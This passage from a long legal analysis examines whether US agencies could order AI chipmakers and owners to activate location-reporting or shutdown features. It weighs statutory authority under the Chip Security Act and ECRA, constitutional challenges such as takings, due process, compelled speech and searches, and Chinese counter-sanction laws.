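A court might not accept that. The Act's main purpose is to find out whether chips have been diverted, and a kill switch does not help with that. The examples of chip security mechanisms are all ways of checking on chips, so a judge could read the general words before them as covering only such checks. The judge might also think that Congress wrote the list to reassure chipmakers and meant it to forbid something. Even if Commerce could require a restricting feature in this way, it could do so only "at the time" of an export or transfer, so it could not switch off a chip that stayed where it was.

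The Act excludes domestic chips. Even without that exclusion, Commerce would need another law to impose the Act's main requirement on them, because no other provision of the Act would extend the requirement to those chips.

Excluding hardware changes makes little difference to chips already sold, since an activation order could never add hardware to them. If anything, the exclusion encourages Commerce to rely on firmware, which older chips can receive.

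### What would happen to BIS's existing powers

The same list contains an item meant to preserve BIS's other powers. Read with the list's opening words, it provides that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to "limit any other enforcement authority" under ECRA or any other law. The wording is odd, because nobody expected the Secretary to limit the department's own authority. The drafters probably meant that the Act itself does not limit that authority.

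Even with that repair, the item may cover less than BIS would want. It preserves "enforcement" authority, so BIS could plainly go on investigating smugglers, issuing subpoenas and seizing chips. It is less clear whether that authority includes clause (7) of section 4813, on measures for compliance, because ECRA puts the clause in a list of general regulatory powers rather than in its section on enforcement. BIS would argue that a measure for compliance is a way of enforcing export controls, and a chipmaker would respond that making rules is different from enforcing them.

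If the chipmaker won that point, the Act could make an activation order under clause (7) harder to defend. Courts often infer that when Congress has dealt with a subject in detail, an agency may not use a vaguer law to go further. The Act provides for a study, deadlines, a choice of mechanisms and a trigger. A BIS order that skipped all of these and made every owner in Malaysia install location firmware next month would look like an attempt to avoid them. The chipmaker's lawyers would also argue that Congress considered which chips to cover and chose those that somebody exports or transfers.

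Clause (7) would probably keep its current meaning. An order that supported the Act, such as one that barred owners from disabling a mechanism the Act required, would have a stronger legal basis than it would today, while an order that contradicted the Act would have a weaker one.

The Act's consultation requirements would change BIS's procedure less than they appear to. Commerce would have to publish a proposed rule and consult the industry, which ECRA does not require. But the Act also adopts ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a chipmaker who thought Commerce had ignored its comments would have to rely on the narrow *ultra vires* claim. A clear duty to consult would at least give the court a definite limit to enforce.

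### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association raised its doubts about feasibility in March 2026, as the House committee took up the bill. Nvidia has argued that controls built into chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. Rehman assumes that pressure from the association lengthened the bill's deadlines, but offers no evidence.

Newsroom America reported in November that Representative Foster, one of the bill's leading supporters, says Nvidia privately took a different view. Foster trained as a physicist and would be hard to mislead about the engineering, but he wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence at cloud companies abroad is stronger evidence that tracking is feasible.

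Nvidia's software does not fully answer the objection, because it estimates a chip's location for customers who want to cooperate. A mechanism under the Act would have to provide "reliable verification" even for customers who might not, including any who managed to extract a chip's key. Nvidia's success also doesn't show that its competitors could do the same, since their chips may lack the same keys and attestation features. Even if the association is wrong that tracking is infeasible, it may be right that nobody has tested it against a serious smuggler.

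The June text partly addresses this by requiring only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so a maker could not be fined for failing to invent something. But the same words could limit the first rule to the technology of late 2026, so that a better method developed during the rulemaking would have to wait for the later assessments. A reluctant Commerce Department could also use them to justify doing little, by finding that only audits were feasible.

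A prototype would probably be enough to show that a technique was feasible, because "feasible" does not require a finished product. That would favour the government in the case of the H100. The maker could still fairly argue that a method was not "appropriate" for an older chip if the firmware would be expensive and few units remained in use.

Objections about security have more substance. Attackers could study any new channel through which a chip answers outside servers, and a firmware mistake could affect every chip that runs it. For enhanced mechanisms, the Act directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. For the first set of mechanisms, it mostly relies on consultation and on a statement that it does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. Signed replies to a landmark need much less access than a remote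 off-switch does, so the risk, though not zero, should be smaller than Nvidia's warnings about kill switches imply.

Chipmakers also fear that foreign customers will buy Chinese chips that do not report on them. To address this, the Act provides for an annual assessment of foreign competitors and lets Commerce waive any of the Act's requirements. Commerce would first have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its powers under ECRA had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the Act. It would then have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days before waiving a requirement.

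All of those findings are necessary, so a complaint about lost sales would not be enough. Commerce would first have to use ECRA against the foreign chips, as BIS did when it warned companies about Huawei's Ascend processors. An administration that disliked the Act might find it easier to write a weak rule than to justify a waiver.

### The test case with and without the Act

Suppose the June text became law on 31 December 2026, and a year later Commerce required timed pings for chips going to Malaysia. The maker in the test case still exports the model in question.

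Under the Act, the maker would have to finish and sign the location firmware or stop selling that model to Malaysia. Without the Act, BIS can get the same result through licence conditions, but only for sales that need a licence, and it must negotiate or impose the conditions sale by sale. An order under clause (7) would face the objection that ECRA does not let BIS make a company develop a new function. The Act would remove that objection for new exports across the whole industry at once.

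The Act would help mostly indirectly with the 30,000 chips already in Malaysia. Their owner would not have to install the firmware as long as it kept using the chips in the same way. But any new chips it bought would have to report, and an operator that runs the same driver on all its machines might find it easier to let the old ones report too. Commerce could also send inspectors or ask for serial numbers, and it would have a reasonable argument for requiring the owner to switch on software that already worked. Any chips the company resold would need a mechanism first.

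The Act would change little for the 60,000 chips in American data centres, because nobody would have to activate anything until an owner exported them. Chips sent to a buyer in Malaysia, for example, would need working location reporting when they left the United States. This could help with one kind of smuggling, in which a front company buys chips lawfully in the United States and then ships them abroad. A shipment without the mechanism would be illegal even if its paperwork listed a harmless destination.

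The Act is meant to keep chips out of China, but these 10,000 are already there. Each time a smuggler sold one to another Chinese firm, the sale would be a further violation, as an in-country transfer of a chip without the required mechanism. Commerce's power to verify the location of exported chips would legally cover them, but Commerce would have no location reports from them to check. The register might help more. Once BIS had matched the chips it could find against the maker's sales records, it could trace the 10,000 remaining serial numbers to the companies that first bought them.

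## Limits set by the Constitution and by how courts read statutes

A company that receives an activation order can argue that no statute authorises the order, or that the Constitution forbids it even if one does. ECRA blocks most ordinary suits against BIS but not constitutional claims, so chipmakers would rely on those claims more than regulated companies usually do.

### A President acting without a statute

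In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the steel mills so that an imminent strike would not stop production. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman this power, as the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains.

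Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarises his three categories. A President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is uncertain. The President's power is weakest when he or she acts against Congress's express or implied wishes. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already provided other ways to take property. Other justices stressed that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

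The President could at least argue that ECRA or IEEPA authorises a reporting order for chips abroad. An order covering chips that American firms own and keep at home, if not based on the DPA, would probably fall into the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, owners would argue that it had chosen to exclude domestic chips, although the June text does not clearly forbid covering them.

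An order to activate a restricting feature looks more like the steel seizure, because the government would be taking control of working private equipment. Owners would add that Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire in 1953. Government lawyers would answer that the President has independent powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces, and that Congress can accept a practice by not objecting to it for years, as it had with the settlements in the Iranian assets case. But there is no history of activation orders that Congress could have accepted, and Truman lost the steel case even though the army needed steel for a war.

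### The major questions doctrine

In the tariff ruling, only three justices supported the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to grant very important powers in clear terms. Max Sarinsky, a lawyer at New York University, concluded in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* that at least five justices would apply the doctrine, if at all, only to a power that is new, transforms the role of whoever claims it, and has vast economic and political significance.

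An order to activate location reporting would be new, and it might transform BIS's role from controlling where goods go to deciding what they must do. But it would cost so little to carry out that it would hardly have vast significance. By comparison, the U.S. Supreme Court has applied the major questions doctrine to a $430 billion cancellation of student debt and an eviction ban worth nearly $50 billion.

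A restricting feature could meet the third condition. At $30,000 each, the 60,000 American chips in the test case cost $1.8 billion, which is small by those standards, but courts also consider how far the claimed power extends. If clause (7) of section 4813 let BIS switch off these chips, it would let BIS switch off every AI chip that American companies have sold, and much of the economy now depends on those chips.

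The government would reply that the doctrine doesn't apply to foreign affairs and national security. Justice Kavanaugh and two colleagues took that view in their dissent. Chief Justice Roberts rejected that view for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress alone, but he left open whether it holds for "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, applied Justice Gorsuch's approach to chip export controls. Gorsuch would look at whether the President has any power of his own if the statute fails. Del Terzo thinks the President has no such power over civilian chips, since only Congress can stop a company from selling its products abroad. The President's role as commander in chief might give him some authority over chips with clear military uses. Del Terzo also notes that ECRA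 is more specific than IEEPA, which makes it harder to challenge under the major questions doctrine.

The major questions doctrine may be losing support. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), law professor Ronald Levin points out that Justice Barrett now treats the doctrine as ordinary statutory interpretation, and that nothing in Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in the tariff case suggests he would have decided it differently without the doctrine. A chipmaker would therefore do better to argue that "measures for compliance" does not ordinarily mean writing new firmware, and to use the doctrine as support.

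### The end of deference to agencies

For forty years, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court abolished this rule, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The case concerned a fisheries agency's monitoring rule, which required owners of herring boats to carry observers and pay for them. The owners said the statute did not allow the agency to charge them.

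This helps a chipmaker, because the government's reading of clause (7) is possible but probably not the best one. It helps even more if the government orders activation of a restricting feature, because ECRA gives less support for such an order.

The government has two replies. First, the Court based *Loper Bright* on the part of the Administrative Procedure Act from which ECRA exempts BIS, so a chipmaker would still have only the narrow *ultra vires* claim. Second, the Court accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, and cited words such as "appropriate" as a sign that it has. The Chip Security Act uses that word in the provision granting power to verify a chip's location. A judge would decide the limits of that discretion, and Commerce would choose within them.

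*Loper Bright* would matter more in a suit against an agency carrying out an IEEPA order, because the Administrative Procedure Act applies to such suits. It should also help a company prosecuted for refusing an ECRA order. A judge would have to interpret the statute before a jury could convict, and courts resolve serious doubts about what a criminal statute means in the defendant's favour.

### New duties for old sales

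Barbara Landgraf sued her employer over sexual harassment. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law allowing damages in such cases. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to apply the new law to what had happened before it passed.

Under *Landgraf*, a judge first checks whether Congress clearly said that the law covers past events. If it did not, the judge considers whether applying the law would take away rights people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or "impose new duties with respect to transactions already completed". If so, the judge presumes that Congress did not intend the law to apply that way. Under *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), agencies can make retroactive rules only if Congress has expressly given them that power, and ECRA does not expressly grant it.

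The maker has a stronger retroactivity claim than the owner. If BIS ordered Nvidia to write location firmware because it had sold certain chips in 2025, the order would attach a new duty to a lawful, completed sale. An order requiring an owner to switch on finished location software from next July would instead govern how the owner runs its chips in future. In *Landgraf*, the Supreme Court noted that a new zoning rule may upset an owner's plans, and a gambling ban may harm someone who has started to build a casino, without either law being retroactive.

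The casino example also weakens the case of owners who object to a feature that restricts their chips. They paid for full speed, but a cap would limit only future use. The presumption against retroactivity would protect them if the government penalised them for how the chips were used before the rule.

Government lawyers could make the same argument about the maker by describing its duty as a condition of continuing to sell or support chips. This argument works for models the maker still supports, but poorly for those it has abandoned. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating expressly that the law covers chips already sold, which the Chip Security Act's main requirement does not do.

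### When a restriction becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts almost always require payment when the government physically takes or occupies property, but usually not when it only regulates how the property is used.

Three Supreme Court cases define physical takings. *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) concerned a New York law that made landlords accept cable television equipment on their buildings. The Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) extended this protection to movable goods, after the government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day,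 120 days a year. The Court called this a taking of the farmers' right to keep people out.

An owner could bring only a weak takings claim by comparing location firmware, which occupies some of the chip's memory, to the cable box in *Loretto*, or landmark pings to the union organisers' visits in *Cedar Point*. The Court said in *Loretto* that governments may still require landlords to install smoke detectors and mailboxes, and the owner of a chip already runs firmware that the maker controls. *Cedar Point* exempts ordinary safety inspections, and a ping intrudes much less than a visit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location software of the kind it supports couldn't alter a chip's performance. If so, the owner keeps everything it paid for, and its claim should fail.

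*Horne* would matter if the government required owners to reserve a share of their computing for government use. If a cap only slows the chip, nobody receives the lost output, so courts would judge the cap under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused permission for an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, lists the test's three factors: how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the government's action resembles a classic compulsory purchase.

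Reducing a chip's output can reduce its value by a larger percentage. Suppose a chip cost $30,000 and will last five years, and after two years the government orders firmware that cuts its output by 20%. If the chip loses value evenly, it is worth $18,000 just before the order. Suppose it also earns $2 an hour and costs $1 an hour to power, house and maintain. The order reduces income to $1.60 an hour. If running costs stay the same, hourly profit falls from $1 to 60 cents, or by 40%. The owner then loses about $7,200 a chip, compared with $3,600 if the chip's value fell by only 20%. The total loss for the 60,000 American chips is about $432 million.

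That might still not be a taking, because the Supreme Court has upheld land-use rules that reduced property values by 75% in one case and 87.5% in another. However, a 50% cut would eliminate this chip's profit, and an expired licence that left it at 1% of its speed would leave it worth little more than scrap.

Courts normally treat a rule that destroys all of a property's economic use as a taking without weighing the three factors, but this total-loss rule may apply only to land. The Court said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. Musser describes a case about tobacco companies' secret formulas in which two appeals judges agreed that there had been a taking but disagreed about whether the total-loss rule covered more than land.

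The government would stress that AI chips are heavily regulated and that buyers know it. This argument is more convincing for a company that imported its chips under licence than for one in Ohio that never needed a licence. For diverted chips, the government could argue that it owes no compensation for property used to break the law. Musser adds that the government may sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, though a smuggling problem that has lasted for years is hard to describe as an emergency.

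Trade secrets can also be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Court held that the government could owe compensation for using pesticide data after promising to keep it secret. A cloud company might consider the size and location of its clusters a trade secret. Giving BIS this information confidentially would probably not destroy the secret, but publishing it could. ECRA's confidentiality rule would strengthen the company's claim.

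Even a good takings claim would seldom stop an activation order, because the usual remedy is money, which owners seek in the Court of Federal Claims while the order remains in force. Musser recommends that regulators create a compensation process in advance, as the pesticide law did with arbitration. For a feature that restricts the chip, this would reduce the risk of a court striking down the whole scheme.

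### Notice and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedures would reduce that risk, and the government's need to act.

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision. A federal appeals court nevertheless held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) that the government should have told Ralls what it planned, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government did not have to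 reveal classified material.

An American company individually ordered to switch on location reporting could ask for notice and a chance to respond. Because its chips would work as before, its interest would be modest, and a letter giving it two weeks to answer might be enough. A general rule covering every chip of a given model requires no individual hearing, because this kind of due process protects people whom the government singles out.

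Features that restrict a chip's use need much more care because mistakes are expensive. If a chip shuts down automatically after missing three location checks, a broken network link could trigger the shutdown as easily as smuggling could, and idle an innocent owner's data centre. The owner would have a strong claim to a warning and a quick way to correct the mistake, even if a general rule had created the shutdown system.

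The government could reply that a warning would let smugglers move the chips. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), where officials gave the owner no warning before seizing a yacht that had been used to carry marijuana. That reasoning would justify acting quickly against particular suspected chips and holding a prompt hearing afterward, but not denying a hearing to a known U.S. company whose chips are installed in fixed racks. If a chipmaker or owner won on due process, the government could often issue the same order again after following a fair procedure.

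### Firmware and compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The best-known cases on whether code is speech arose from export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, each challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption software online. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court held that source code can express ideas among programmers, but it later withdrew the decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

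In 2016, Apple argued that the order to help unlock the San Bernardino iPhone compelled speech because it would make Apple's engineers write and sign software they considered dangerous. The case ended before a court ruled on the argument.

A chipmaker could make the same argument. Its best evidence might be its signature, because customers rely on that signature as the maker's assurance. A company forced to sign code it considers unsafe could say that the government is forcing it to give a false assurance.

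Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that compelling cloud companies to build a way around their own encryption would violate the First Amendment, because their encryption expresses a public commitment to privacy. She distinguishes this from requiring them to report routine facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts generally allow the government to require commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

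Location reports are about as factual as a disclosure can be. The burden of providing them depends on whether the chipmaker already has the software, so a smaller maker that had to build it would have a stronger objection than Nvidia. Nvidia would also struggle to argue that location reporting contradicts its beliefs, because it has required foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence.

Nvidia has a stronger free-speech argument against a kill switch, which it has publicly condemned as dangerous. Lu's reasoning would favour Nvidia here, since the order would force the company to ship something it has publicly rejected. The government would answer that firmware is a machine part written in code, and that the order concerns the part's function rather than any message. Many courts accept this distinction between functional and expressive code. Where code is both, they usually ask whether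 the rule serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

The government probably has the better argument on compelled speech. If every compelled line of code were protected speech, carmakers could resist software recalls on First Amendment grounds. A court could avoid part of the problem by letting the chipmaker tell customers that it was acting under an order and disagreed with it.

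### Location reports as searches

The Fourth Amendment bars the government from carrying out unreasonable searches or seizures. The government usually conducts a search when it intrudes on something people reasonably expect to keep private. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that obtaining a week of a suspect's phone location records was a search, even though the phone company held them.

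*Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in June 2026, concerned location records that police obtained from Google while investigating a bank robbery. The records covered phones near the bank, and Google had logged each phone's location about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. The Court rejected the government's arguments that two hours of such data was too little to count as a search and that users had shared it with Google voluntarily.

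A chipmaker or owner might therefore claim that constant location reports are a search, but both decisions rested on what phones reveal about people. People carry their phones home, to the doctor and to political meetings, while a data-centre chip usually stays in one rack. Timed pings are also far less precise, and a report that a chip is somewhere near Columbus, Ohio, reveals almost nothing about anyone's private life.

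Owners have a better argument based on property. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court held that police conducted a search when they attached a tracking device to a suspect's car, because they physically intruded on it to gather information. Requiring a company to install tracking code on somebody else's chip would be fairly similar. Justice Gorsuch would rely on property more generally. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), he treated location data in *Chatrie* as the phone owner's property.

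The government could not avoid the constitutional limits on searches by having the chip maker collect the reports. Lu explains that a private company can become the government's agent when the law compels it to search. She also finds that courts are divided over whether customers consent to searches by accepting terms of service, so a vague sentence in a firmware licence may not be enough to establish consent.

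A court could find that pings are a search and still uphold them as reasonable. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is the closest guide for businesses. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before complying. It left the duty to keep records in place.

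BIS could satisfy *Patel* by letting an owner object before reporting began and having someone outside the investigation decide the objection. It would not need to hold a hearing before every ping. The government might also argue that AI chips belong to a closely regulated industry, where inspectors need less permission. But in *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. Gun dealing is the closest of these to running a commercial data centre, but the two are not very similar.

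Chip reports that reveal more would face more resistance. Lu thinks the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect basic figures on computing use, but does protect encrypted content. A location feature that also copied a customer's model or training data would lose most of the legal advantages of a ping that reports only location.

The government seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of it. Using a restricting feature to disable a chip remotely probably qualifies, even though the chip stays in its rack. Officials would normally need a warrant or an urgent reason to do this. They could get a warrant for chips they had good cause to believe were stolen or smuggled, but not for 60,000 chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

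### Who can sue

To sue in federal court, a company must show that the order has injured it or is about to, and that a ruling could remedy the injury. A chipmaker ordered to write firmware clearly meets this test. So does an American owner whose chips the firmware would change, even if the government addressed the order only to the chipmaker. A cloud customer who fears slower service would have more trouble, at least until the service slowed. Each party generally has to assert its own rights. Nvidia could object to compelled speech, but a Fourth Amendment objection to tracking an owner's chips would normally have to come from the owner.

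Foreign owners abroad have far fewer constitutional grounds for challenging an order. The Supreme Court had already held that the government could not require American aid groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), it ruled that the groups' foreign affiliates had no such protection, because foreign citizens and organisations outside US territory generally have no rights under the Constitution. It treated the affiliates as separate legal entities, even though they worked closely with the American groups.

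The Malaysian company in the test case therefore could not normally bring a speech, search or due process claim about its chips in Malaysia. An American cloud company could have the same problem if it held its Malaysian chips through a local subsidiary. If the American parent owned the chips directly, it would keep its constitutional rights, so whether a company had a case could depend on how it had arranged its ownership.

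Foreigners have some constitutional protection for property inside the United States, and a foreign company with substantial connections to the country may have more. Buying American chips might not be enough to establish such a connection. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), a woman in Uzbekistan said local officials had demolished her cafeteria at the request of the neighbouring US embassy. An appeals court rejected her takings claim because she had no substantial connection with the United States apart from the alleged taking.

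A foreign owner can still argue that BIS has exceeded its statute, as the Xinjiang textile company did. The American maker can also challenge an order about chips in Malaysia on its own behalf, since the order would control its engineers in California. But it may not want to. Del Terzo notes that companies subject to export controls tend to avoid lawsuits because they don't want more attention from the regulator. A chipmaker with billions of dollars of licence applications pending at BIS has an especially good reason to settle.

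### Which challenges are strongest

The list below ranks the challenges an American maker or owner could bring, with 1 the strongest. The ranking applies to a reporting order that needs new firmware and a restricting order that stops chips or slows them severely.

| Challenge | Reporting feature | Restricting feature | Usual result of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority in the statute | 1 | 1 | The order falls |
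| New duty attached to an old sale | 2 | 5 | The order no longer covers earlier sales |
| Unreasonable search or seizure | 3 | 3 | Officials need a warrant or prior review |
| No notice or chance to reply | 4 | 2 | The government must follow a fair procedure |
| Compelled speech | 5 | 6 | The maker need not write or sign the code |
| Taking without compensation | 6 | 4 | The government pays the owner |

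The argument about authority ranks first for both reporting and restricting features because it is the most likely to defeat an order completely, though ECRA's limits on judicial review make it harder to win than it should be. The constitutional claims against reporting are weak enough that a clear statute with a basic right to object would probably survive them. Orders to activate restricting features would remain vulnerable even under a clear statute, because Congress cannot remove an owner's right to a hearing or to compensation. Compelled speech ranks last against these orders only because the other claims become much stronger when a chip stops working. The Malaysian company could normally use only the first two arguments, which depend on how courts read statutes and not on whether the Constitution protects the company.

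## What other countries' laws would allow or forbid

The Malaysian company has few constitutional claims in an American court, but Malaysian law protects its computers. A US activation order binds an American chipmaker wherever its chips are, but the resulting update may still be illegal in the country that receives it. China has gone furthest in resisting such foreign orders. Britain and the European Union can also make companies change technology already in use, and they could use those powers on an American chipmaker.

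### China's summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to fit within US export limits. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator said it acted because US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The regulator did not name the experts or describe any mechanism in the H20. A bill in Congress and some expert opinion were enough to prompt the summons, although no US agency had ordered Nvidia to activate anything.

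Nvidia said its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025). In its blog post, Nvidia warned that kill switches would help hackers. It cited the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping its own access to them. Researchers found flaws in the design, and users did not trust it.

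The Clipper chip is better evidence about trust than about hacking. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. A chipmaker could cite this flaw to show that owners will find ways around a compulsory feature.

Nvidia's denial also did not address China's real worry. The company could truthfully say that the H20 contained no kill switch, but it still held the signing key and could not rule out that a later US order would force it to sign new firmware. That gave Chinese officials a reason to prefer chips whose firmware no American company controls, even if they did not believe that a backdoor existed.

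H20 sales were poor after the summons, which was only one of several causes. Nvidia shipped none to Chinese customers in the quarter it reported that August (Fortune, 2025), but that quarter ended before the summons, and the United States had effectively banned the chip for most of it. After the summons, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). H20 sales the next quarter were about $50 million, out of $57 billion in total revenue. On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress blamed the missing orders on "geopolitical issues" and stronger competition in China.

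Later trade in the more powerful H200 suggests that Beijing's permission matters more than buyers' fear of being tracked. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Beijing's stated aim in withholding approval was to depend less on American technology, and an activation order would give it another reason to do so.

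### Chinese penalties for obeying a foreign order

Since 2020 China has passed a series of laws against companies that carry out foreign sanctions and similar measures, and it added two decrees in spring 2026. Four sets of rules matter most for an activation order.

| Rule | Conduct that could break it | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021) | Giving a foreign law enforcement body data stored in China without approval | Fines of up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, or suspension of business |
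| Commerce Ministry's blocking rules (2021) | Obeying a foreign measure that the ministry has ordered people to ignore | Warning, order to correct, fine |
| State Council Decree 834 (2026) | Breaking off normal dealings with Chinese companies, or unlawfully collecting supply-chain information in China | For foreign firms that break off dealings, limits on trade and investment |
| State Council Decree 835 (2026) | Helping to carry out a foreign measure that the Justice Ministry has found improper | Frozen assets, trade bans, fines, damages suits |

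China's Decree 835 is the broadest of these laws. The Justice Ministry, with other departments, considers whether a foreign measure breaks international law, whether the foreign state has an adequate connection with the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. Once the ministry announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*. Chinese companies can apply for an exemption. Zheng, Ying and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun read the ban as covering people outside China too, so it could in principle apply to engineers in California.

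China could put an American maker that activated chips there on a "Malicious Entity List". It could freeze the maker's assets in China, refuse visas to its staff, forbid Chinese companies to trade with it, and extend these measures to firms the maker controls. The chips' owners could also sue the maker for damages in Chinese courts. Several Chinese courts already accepted damages claims in 2026 under an older counter-sanctions law, according to Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026). In a Nanjing case described in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign firm that had stopped paying it because of another country's sanctions.

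None of this follows automatically from a US order, because the Justice Ministry must first make a finding about the order. By late August 2026 the ministry had made only two findings, both against the European Union. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* explains that EU officials investigating foreign subsidies had asked for information held in China about Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the online retailer JD.com. In the JD.com case the ministry objected to the amount of information the EU wanted from inside China, but did not dispute the EU's right to investigate. The ministry had not yet listed any company or issued an order forbidding a named company to comply.

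Compulsory location reports would resemble those EU requests, since a foreign regulator would again be collecting facts about Chinese companies from inside China. The ministry would probably find the reports easier to condemn than the EU's questions, because the EU was at least investigating business in Europe. Chu reported for Reuters that the state news agency Xinhua has said China could use the decree against the effects abroad of other countries' export controls.

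Decree 834 could put chipmakers at legal risk for obeying US law. General Prohibition Ten forbids them to service a chip they know to be smuggled, but the Chinese holder may have broken no Chinese law by buying it and could complain that refusing support interrupted a "normal transaction". Neither decree defines that phrase, as Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026) point out in *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction*. If China relied on the harm test, it would also have to show substantial harm, or the threat of it, to its supply chains, and a few unsupported GPUs would hardly cause that.

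The Commerce Ministry's older blocking rules could matter outside China. The ministry first used them in May 2026, when it ordered Chinese people and companies not to comply with US sanctions on five oil refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It could issue a similar order about the US rules on renting GPUs to Chinese companies in Malaysia. A Chinese tenant there might then have to refuse to cooperate with a US audit. The Malaysian owner could still report where its chips were, because the May order bound only Chinese citizens and organisations.

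### What a ping sends out of China

China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The ban applies even if no ministry has made a finding. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls, so a Chinese data centre would almost certainly need approval to send it a list of chip serial numbers and addresses.

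Timed pings are harder to classify. A server outside China works out where the chip is from the delay in the chip's signed reply, which does not itself state the location. The chip's maker could argue that no data stored in China had left the country. If the maker owned the server, it could also argue that it gave a foreign agency nothing until it passed on the location, which it had calculated abroad.

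A Chinese regulator is unlikely to accept either point, because the mere possibility of tracking led to the H20 summons. It could also invoke the Cybersecurity Law, which requires suppliers of network products to tell users and get their consent when a product collects user information. Whether a chip's location counts as user information is debatable, but a secret feature would be hard to defend under that rule. The personal information law should matter less, since a GPU's location doesn't normally identify anyone.

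The Chip Security Act makes an allowance for countries with data localisation laws, but this may not help with China, where no arrangement is likely to work without the Chinese government's consent.

### Changing a computer in a friendly country

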